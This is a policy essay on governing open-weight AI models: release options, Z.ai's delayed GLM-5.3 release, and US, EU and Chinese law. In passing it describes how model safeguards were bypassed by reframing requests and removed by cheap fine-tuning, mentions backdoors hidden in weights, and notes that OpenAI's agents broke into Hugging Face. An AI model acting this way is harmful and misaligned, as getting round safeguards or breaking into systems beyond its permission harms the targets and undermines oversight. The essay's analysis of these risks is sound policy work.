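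Anthropic sells only closed models, so it would benefit from restrictions on cheap alternatives. Amodei's rejection of a ban is more credible because it goes against that interest. His support for chip controls and action against distillation doesn't gain credibility in this way, because both would slow down Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

In a statement quoted by CSET, Andrew Ng, who founded the education company DeepLearning.AI, argued that companies that would prefer not to compete with open source were persuading politicians to require licences for large models, and that this would dramatically slow innovation. His company's newsletter welcomed GLM-5.3 in an article titled *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The article urges developers to keep publishing and suggests that the alarm may exceed the threat, citing Kimi K3's poor results on ExploitBench. That is weak support, since Kimi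 K3 is a different model and GLM-5.3 did much better on the same test.

Ng may be right about some companies' motives, but a self-interested warning can still be true. Likewise, Huang's interest in selling GPUs has no bearing on whether defenders need open models. When claims can be checked, as with GLM-5.3's test scores, it is better to rely on results that testers with opposing interests have reproduced.

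### Between open and closed

A developer has several options besides publishing weights immediately and never publishing them.

| Option | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staged release | Offer a smaller or closed version first and open it up in steps | Others may publish an equivalent before the last step |
| Vetted access | Give approved people access through a controlled service | Somebody has to choose who is approved |
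| Delayed publication | Announce the model now and publish the weights later | The protection ends when the weights come out |
| Risk tiers | Let test results decide how open the release may be | Tests can miss what a model can do |

According to *Media Monitor*, many experts favour staged release, starting with a closed service. The developer can then learn how people try to misuse the model from their real requests, which it couldn't see if they ran private copies. But good behaviour on a closed service is weak evidence of how the model will behave without its filters. Before publishing the weights, the developer also needs to modify the model as an attacker would and test the result, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

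Vetted access is much safer if approved users never receive the weights. Meta gave LLaMA's weights to approved researchers, and a single leak made them available to everyone. Anthropic's partners could use Mythos Preview only through a service, so a partner who broke the rules would have lost access. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes a similar programme with two levels of access for approved defenders.

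When access requires approval, the people left out are often those who most need help, such as volunteers who maintain widely used software. OpenAI itself, in its cyber security plan, opposes both unrestricted release and limiting powerful tools to a few selected organisations. Users can also lose approval suddenly, as foreign users of Anthropic's models did in June.

Özcan and colleagues want to replace the choice between open and closed with levels of openness based on assessed risk. Under such a system, a model that gives no meaningful help with attacks could be published immediately. One that helps experts a little might need a delay and warnings to software makers, and one that lets a novice build a working attack might be available only through a monitored service. The White House was reportedly considering a similar threshold in August 2026. Transformer's *America’s sloppiness could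 boost China’s AI race* describes a plan to extend the White House's AI framework to open-weight models once they reached the hacking ability of Mythos.

Measuring a model well enough to place it in the right tier is difficult. Japan's AI Safety Institute at first scored GLM-5.3 well below its predecessor because of the settings in the institute's own test software. A regulator who had relied on that result would have put one of the most capable hacking models in the world in the lowest tier. If a test wrongly keeps a harmless model closed, the developer can release it the following month, but nobody can recall a dangerous model once its weights are published. A sensible system would therefore require more evidence to open a model than to hold it back.

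### The two-week delay of GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 but said it would wait two weeks to publish the weights, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Z.ai wrote in its description of the model on Hugging Face that this ability developed faster than it expected as it scaled up training. According to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified a delay on safety grounds.

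Reports differ on who could use the model in the meantime. Axios describes a programme that gave access only to selected security partners in controlled environments. But SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* lists GLM-5.3 as available from launch through Z.ai's API and subscriptions. Z.ai may have offered ordinary customers a filtered version and its partners a fuller one. If so, the delay restricted access to the weights much more than use of the model.

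More is known about the tests before the launch than about those during the delay. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that Z.ai worked with Tsinghua and Nankai universities and with security companies including Qi An Xin, Venustech and Tencent's Xuanwu Lab. They used the model to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including some in Android, Windows and macOS. The flaws had gone unnoticed for an average of 26.6 years, according to SemiAnalysis, and the oldest dated from 1981.

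Those trials measured how useful the model is for finding flaws, not whether it is safe to publish. When the weights came out on 28 August, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported that Z.ai said it had spent the two extra weeks on a comprehensive safety evaluation. Z.ai has not said who carried out the evaluation, what would have counted as failing, or what the results were. The model's page on Hugging Face gives scores on more than a dozen benchmarks but no results from the evaluation.

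Z.ai also added systems to screen risky requests, systems to monitor the model's work, and training to refuse malicious tasks. Only the refusal training comes with the weights. Anthropic's testers could still get past the refusals easily a month after the release, so two weeks of strengthening had not achieved much. The licence adds little protection against criminal gangs, because it requires a security review only from organisations with annual revenue above $10 billion that want to offer the model as a service.

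Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what can happen during it. In rough terms, it is worthwhile if

p × q × H + D > C

where p is the chance that the model is too dangerous to publish, q is the chance that the tests reveal this and the developer then withholds it, and H is the harm avoided by withholding it. D is the value of the extra time to defenders, and C is the cost of making everybody else wait. If p is 5% and q is 40%, the first term is 2% of H, so even without any benefit to defenders the delay pays off if the harm avoided is more than 50 times its cost. That is plausible for two weeks, because the cost is so small.

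But q may have been close to zero for GLM-5.3. Z.ai announced at the start that the weights would be available in two weeks, so it evidently expected to publish them regardless of the evaluation's results. H was also smaller than for a model without close competitors, since another developer might soon have published something similar. Most of the benefit therefore had to come from D, the time for defenders.

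Two weeks is little time to fix software. Security researchers commonly give a developer 90 days to correct a flaw before they publish the details. When GLM-5.3 launched, Z.ai's public ledger listed 53 of the 2,436 flaws as disclosed and the rest as still confidential, according to a summary on baeke.info (2026). Some of the confidential flaws may have been fixed by then, but it is unlikely that the makers of 269 projects repaired most of the others, and got their users to install the repairs, in 14 days. From 28 August, anyone with suitable hardware could search the same programs with the same model.

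Independent testers did not have enough time either. Fasano and colleagues note that the US government's testing centre published its assessment on 17 September, nearly three weeks after the weights were published. Their own study for Anthropic followed on 29 September. Both informed the public, but too late to protect it from the model. Giving outside testers earlier access and promising to wait for their results would have improved the delay more than adding a few days to it.

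The delay was also not much longer than usual. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and published its weights 11 days later, on 27 July, without presenting the gap as a safety measure. During the delay, Z.ai released a smaller model from the same family, GLM-5.3 Flash, with open weights.

Still, Z.ai warned the public before the release, which gave Brockman and others a date to cite. It offered to scan open-source projects for flaws. Maintainers could request a scan without running the model themselves, which spared them the usual barriers to vetted programmes. Z.ai also admitted that it would have no control over how people used or changed the weights. A later developer could do all of this and add what was missing: a published standard for failure, outside testers, and a release date that depends on the results.

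## Can governments restrict the publication of weights?

A government can stop developers who are subject to its laws from publishing weights, but no government can undo a release, because copies remain on private disks. Most of the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from China, so American and European officials had little power to prevent the releases that worried them most. After a release, officials can still make a model harder to get or riskier to misuse by acting against the hubs and hosting companies that distribute it, controlling the chips that run it, or regulating the people who use it.

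### American policy before release

No federal statute requires a developer to get permission before publishing weights. In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the evidence instead of immediately restricting publication, as ComplexDiscovery notes. Monitoring works well for a danger that grows slowly and gives warning, but badly if the first clear evidence is an attack by someone who already has the weights.

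In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an export rule that covered weights directly. According to *The Open-Weight Paradox*, the rule created a new category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced closed models. Sending those weights abroad would have required a licence, but the rule exempted published weights. A company would therefore have needed permission to move its secret weights to a foreign data centre, but not to publish them on Hugging Face. The exemption has some logic, because a licence requirement can keep secret weights from a particular buyer but has no effect once anyone can download them.

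The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before it was due to take effect. Cheung and Wang (2026) conclude in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that this left the US government with no legal tool for controlling weights. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged American open models and left the decision to publish with the developer.

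Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, set up a voluntary programme in which developers can give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. Agencies are to develop classified tests for deciding which models the programme covers. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, but in practice the administration has since become stricter. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body called the SI Force gave leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors, and describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach.

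Members of Congress have proposed giving the government firmer powers:

- In July 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, House members introduced a "kill switch" bill. It would let the government shut down or restrict risky models, as Baeza Garcia (2026) reports in *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*.
- In September, Senate negotiators drafted a bill that would make AI companies owe a duty of care, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
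- By December there were three more detailed proposals, the SAFE AI, MONITOR and FRONTIER acts. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to test advanced models and block dangerous ones. MONITOR would also require approval before any advanced model's release.

The timing of these powers matters more for open weights than for closed models. A kill switch would work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, but not on copies that other people have downloaded. MONITOR's approval requirement could stop a dangerous American release before the weights are published, but none of the bills would let an American regulator stop Z.ai from uploading a model in China.

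Congress has also considered a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

### Whether weights are speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects publishing, and courts are especially suspicious of laws that require permission to publish. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing system should still include free-speech protections.

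The closest precedents concern program code. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish encryption software. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the court ruled again. In 2001 another appeals court accepted that code can be speech but still upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not the ideas it expressed.

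Weights are probably further from ordinary speech than code is, because programmers read code to learn how something works and nobody can read weights that way. But researchers do learn from studying weights, so a developer might argue that publishing them is scientific communication. The DVD case suggests that a rule would be more likely to survive a court challenge if it covered only models that tests had shown to be dangerous, rather than open weights in general.

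Courts also expect a licensing system to have safeguards. In a 1965 case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required censors to decide quickly and justify any restriction, and it required prompt review by a judge. Regulators could find it difficult to decide quickly about AI models. The US government's testing centre published its assessment of GLM-5.3 nearly five weeks after the model's launch, and a developer could object that such a wait is itself a restriction. But a regulator that had to decide within a few days might miss dangerous abilities.

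### European duties that depend on capability

The European Union's AI Act doesn't require permission to publish weights. It imposes duties on providers of general-purpose models, including foreign companies that offer their models in the EU, and reduces those duties for open models. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights under a free and open-source licence. The reductions don't apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm.

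| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary open model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inform companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

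The reductions end at that point for a good reason. Publishing a model's weights and design gives outsiders some of the information that the first two duties are meant to provide, but it doesn't make the model less dangerous. However, the duty to protect a model from theft makes little sense for open weights, since anyone can download them for free.

The licence can also affect which duties apply. GLM-5.2's MIT licence allows any use. According to ComplexDiscovery, Kimi K3's licence requires companies that earn large revenues by hosting the model to sign a separate agreement. A provider that imposes this restriction probably can't claim the reductions, even though anyone can download its weights.

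The Act presumes systemic risk when a developer uses more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations in training. A common estimate is six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. GLM-5.2 has about 40 billion active weights, so a model like it would reach the threshold at about

10<sup>25</sup> / (6 × 40 × 10<sup>9</sup>) ≈ 42 trillion tokens

By this estimate, a similar model trained on 30 trillion tokens would fall below the threshold, however good it was at hacking. Computation is easier to define in law than danger, but it is only a rough measure of it. For example, Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at hacking through later training, and outsiders can't easily check how much computation that took. The European Commission can designate a model as a systemic risk without relying on the presumption, and it is reviewing the threshold.

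The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model, order the provider to restrict or withdraw it, and fine the provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

These powers are strongest against companies with customers and assets in Europe. A Chinese start-up with neither could ignore a fine. If the Commission ordered a withdrawal, the company could delete its own upload, but European companies that had already downloaded the model would still have it.

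### Who is responsible for an altered copy

A company that substantially changes a model can become the provider of the new version and take on duties under the AI Act. Under the Commission's 2025 guidance, a change usually counts as substantial if it takes more than one-third of the computation used to train the original.

Almost nobody who removes a model's safeguards comes near that threshold. The attacks that O'Brien and colleagues ran on their filtered models used about 0.06% of the original training computation, roughly 600 times less than the threshold. Someone who removes a model's refusals and uploads the result will therefore usually have no duties as a provider of a general-purpose model, even though the change may make the model much more dangerous.

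A lower computation threshold would be hard to enforce because tens of thousands of people, many of them students and hobbyists, have published altered versions of popular models, and regulators couldn't examine them all. It would be more practical to base rules on what a change does than on how much computation it takes, for example by imposing duties on anyone who publishes a version made to assist with attacks. Regulators would still have trouble finding people who publish anonymously or share files privately.

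The original provider can't take over these duties either, because it will learn of most incidents involving private copies only if a victim or investigator reports them.

### China's support for openness and its limits

The Chinese government can prevent most of the releases that concern the US government, because it has authority over Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. So far it has mostly encouraged such releases. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries should "encourage open source and openness". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating this statement as a promise, because Xi also called for security and control in the same speech.

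Cheung and Wang see practical reasons for the policy. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors that China has only 5% of America's computing power. Publishing weights lets developers around the world improve Chinese models, and lets Chinese chip makers adapt their products to those models. Publishing also helps Chinese companies overcome mistrust. A product director at Z.ai said American customers would not accept a Chinese company's online service. Government offices, banks and the army can run open weights offline, without depending on a foreign supplier.

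China has shown signs of tightening control over open models since the spring. At a roundtable held by the country's highest court in May, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of regulation. Developers would register ordinary open models with the government, pass a security assessment before releasing advanced ones, and generally keep the most sensitive ones closed. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options went as far as barring public release, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026).

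On 16 October the ministry and the science ministry published a draft list of new export controls. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, counts 23 AI technologies on the list. The draft would prohibit some exports, including the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data. It would restrict others, which companies could export if they followed the rules. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft would ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of technology for discovering vulnerabilities.

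AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that China's draft rules cover the deployment of restricted models abroad but exclude access through a programming interface. A Chinese company could therefore keep selling foreigners access to a restricted model but would need permission to give them the model itself. If the final rules treat an upload to a public hub as an export, they could end the open release of China's best models.

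The number of models China's proposal would affect depends on its thresholds. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) reports that it would cover models with more than two trillion weights or certain leading capabilities. The report is second-hand, so the figure is uncertain. If it is right, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion weights, would exceed the size limit. The much smaller GLM-5.3 would be covered only because of its capabilities.

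Fedasiuk's *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* (2026) predicted two weeks before the draft that China's most powerful models would not stay freely downloadable. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published later in October, treats the draft as a potential shift in Beijing's policy. "Potential" is accurate because the list itself was still a draft, although some exporters have had to register in advance since 16 October (EconoTimes, *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access*, 2026). Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, so the proposal did not immediately stop releases, even of a model that rivalled Anthropic's Mythos 5 in hacking tests.

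Webster doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the government already monitors Chinese internet users closely and the best models need expensive hardware. He thinks cyber attacks on Chinese interests are a more likely trigger. Companies may also close their models without a government order. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as a service. The Strategist's *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all* cites a forecast that Chinese companies will be unable to keep training expensive models and giving them away.

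### The June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A government can cut off a hosted model quickly. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department telling it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

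The department did not publish its reasons. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) attributes the order to a report that Fable 5's safeguards could be bypassed by asking the model to read a particular program and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same flaws and that no AI company could meet such a strict standard. It had an obvious interest in saying so, but the government published no evidence to the contrary.

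The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the department has often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. But an order covering every foreign national in the world was unprecedented.

Using a hosted model probably does not count as an export. Under American rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can be a "deemed export" to that person's home country, but only if the technology itself is released. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that a customer who sends a question and gets an answer never sees the weights, design or code. The department could reply that a customer can copy a model's abilities through distillation. The essay answers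 that engineers can sometimes work backwards from an ordinary finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover finished programs.

A company challenged the directive in court on 23 June, but the dispute soon ended without settling the legal question. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic in a letter of 30 June that a licence was "no longer required", as quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic had agreed to take steps to limit misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026).

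The same method would not work on GLM-5.2. The directive worked because one American company ran the only authorised copies and could switch them off. For a published model, the department would have to write to everyone who had the files, without knowing who they were. American export rules also concern technology that leaves the United States or reaches foreigners there, whereas an American who downloads a Chinese model is importing it. The rules also exempt software that is already widely available to the public. Hugging Face is an American company, but Chinese scholars cited by Cheung and Wang conclude that weights posted there count as published, so American export controls do not stop them from spreading.

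The directive may have made open weights more attractive to foreign customers. China's October draft would restrict the transfer of weights but not access to services. If both governments continued this way, customers abroad would have neither dependable access to American services nor new Chinese weights to download.

### Hubs and hosting companies

Governments can regulate the hubs that host models more easily than millions of users. Hugging Face can remove a model for everyone who visits the site, and it has removed malware and some models of real people. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services like Hugging Face to let people report illegal content, and they can become liable if they know of such content and leave it up. In the United States, a law called Section 230 protects websites from most civil claims over what their users post, but not from federal criminal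 law or intellectual property claims.

These laws apply to illegal content, and the weights of GLM-5.3 are not illegal. Even for sexual deepfakes, the law covers images better than models. The American Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove a reported sexual image of a real person within 48 hours, but a fine-tuned model that can produce such images is not an image. A law against publishing models made for that purpose would fill this gap without affecting general-purpose models.

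In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened Chinese companies with sanctions or a place on the Entity List if they stole American technology through distillation. According to ComplexDiscovery, an Entity List designation mainly stops companies from supplying the listed firm with controlled American goods, so Americans could still download its models. But sanctions could bar Americans from dealing with the firm, and Hugging Face might then have to close the firm's account.

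Free-speech law could also limit sanctions. The main American sanctions statute does not let the president block the import or export of "informational materials". According to Harvard Law Review, Fable 5 and its answers arguably fall under that term, and someone who downloaded a free Chinese model could make a similar argument about its weights. As of mid-October, the government had put no Chinese open-weight company on the Entity List over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

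Companies that host models know more about misuse than the hubs that distribute weights, because hosts process each request. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that firms providing access are often in the best position to deal with misuse, and that governments should drop export controls that don't work. A law could require hosts to verify customers, look for signs of attacks and keep records for investigators. Such a law might have interrupted Epoch AI's Firefox experiment, which no commercial host blocked.

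Such checks would reduce honest customers' privacy somewhat, and would block some security researchers unless hosts had a way to approve them. A criminal could avoid the checks by using a host in another country or buying a server, but both take more effort than opening an account and leave records that investigators can follow.

### Chips

Large models need chips that few companies make, and chips are much harder to copy than files. The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, which makes it slower and more expensive for Chinese companies to train new models. Liang estimated that China needs four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

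Despite the controls, Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leading American models. Companies can also evade the controls by using chips in a third country. Michael Kratsios of the White House accused Moonshot of using restricted Nvidia chips through infrastructure in Thailand. Even perfect enforcement would do little to prevent misuse of an existing model, because a criminal in Europe or America can legally rent the necessary chips.

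Chip controls are meant to hold back Chinese AI, but they may also be one reason that so much of it is free to download. Webster points out that Chinese companies have trouble serving their customers and training new models with the chips they have. If they publish their models' weights, other companies can provide the computing power to run them.

Some researchers propose building controls into chips. A chip could prove which model it was running, and a more restrictive version might refuse to run unapproved models. This could reach private copies, which no other measure does, but older chips would work as before. The restrictive version would need a list of approved models rather than banned ones, because altering a single weight changes a model's hash and would evade a ban. Someone would have to decide which models to approve, and people who modify models for ordinary purposes would need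 approval for each new version.

### Users

Breaking into computers is illegal whichever model the attacker uses. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting computer crimes committed with AI. Prosecution targets harm directly and leaves honest users alone, but it works only when investigators can find the attacker and the attacker's country cooperates.

American officials have paid more attention to ordinary companies that use Chinese models. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint investigation. It found that many American businesses already use these models because they are cheap, adaptable and nearly as good as the best, and that much of this use is hard to track. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere,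 which makes the coding tool Cursor, as the investigation's main examples.

The committees compare the models with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which American networks bought because it was cheap and later had to remove at a cost of billions of dollars. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a company can replace a model by changing software rather than physical equipment, and a downloaded copy keeps working even if its developer disappears. But a business that has built its products around one model would have to adapt and retest them if it switched, and hidden behaviour in the weights could be as hard to find as a flaw in a router.

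The committees first recommend building an American alternative and finding out which models companies are running. The Trump administration has considered requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Zhou also describes bans on government purchases. These measures could reduce dependence on Chinese suppliers and help a company respond quickly if someone finds a backdoor. They would not stop criminals from using the models, because criminals would not comply with disclosure rules.

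Officials would also have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Writer's Palmyra X6 is based on GLM-5.2, and thousands of people have made models from Alibaba's Qwen. A rule that covered all derivatives would include many American products, but developers could easily avoid a rule that covered only the original files by fine-tuning the model slightly and renaming it. An inspector with both sets of weights could detect this by comparing them, but a company that offers its model only as a service doesn't publish its weights.

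### What a ban could achieve

By July 2026, officials in Washington were discussing banning open-weight models based on their country of origin. A ban could take several forms, each of which would stop different people.

| Rule | What it could stop | What would continue |
|---|---|---|
| American developers may not publish dangerous models | New American releases | Releases from China and elsewhere |
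| American hubs may not carry Chinese weights | The easiest downloads | Foreign hubs and private file sharing |
| American hosts may not run Chinese models | Cheap access for most American customers | Foreign hosts and private servers |
| American companies may not use Chinese models | Open use in business | Use by criminals, foreigners and companies that hide it |
| Chinese developers may not publish their best models | New releases from most of the leading open-weight developers | Leaks and releases from other countries |

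All five would leave existing copies in circulation. Suppose 10,000 owners each have a complete copy of a model, and a ban persuades 99% of them to delete it. The remaining 100 could replace the deleted copies, because each can make and share another in a few hours. Nobody could trace every copy of a model as widely downloaded as GLM-5.2.

This objection is strong against banning a model that is already public, but weaker against restricting the next one. GLM-5.3 will not get better at attacking software unless somebody trains it further or gives it better tools. A rule that kept a much more capable successor private could prevent harm even if every copy of GLM-5.3 remained available. The rule would have to apply in every country with a developer able to build such a model, or at least in the United States and China.

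A ban could also harm defenders more than attackers. Law-abiding companies would give up the model, including those that use it to find flaws in their own software, while criminals would keep it. An article in Tech Policy Press opposes a ban but argues that developers of open models should have the same duty as other AI companies to reduce foreseeable risks. Such a duty is easier to defend than a ban or a complete exemption because it depends on what a model can do. Developers of open models would have to meet it before publishing the weights.

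Smaller countries would have little say in such rules but could lose a great deal. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* uses an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are language models. Of the 40 language-model projects that disclose how they were built, 19 started from an existing open-weight model and four combined this with training from scratch, so more than half depend at least partly on weights that someone else published. Singapore's national programme, for instance, built a recent model on Qwen.

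Open weights do not make these countries fully independent, because they may still need foreign companies for chips and the next version of a model. Lawfare compares Chinese models with the subsidised telecoms equipment that Chinese companies supplied to countries such as Ethiopia, which then found it hard to do without those companies.

The effect on these countries would depend on how a ban was written. A restriction based on how well models perform in tests of hacking or biology might have little effect on a national project that adapts a model to Swahili or Malay, since the project doesn't need a model that can break into browsers. A ban based on country of origin would also remove cheap, ordinary models, and many of these projects can't afford to train a replacement.
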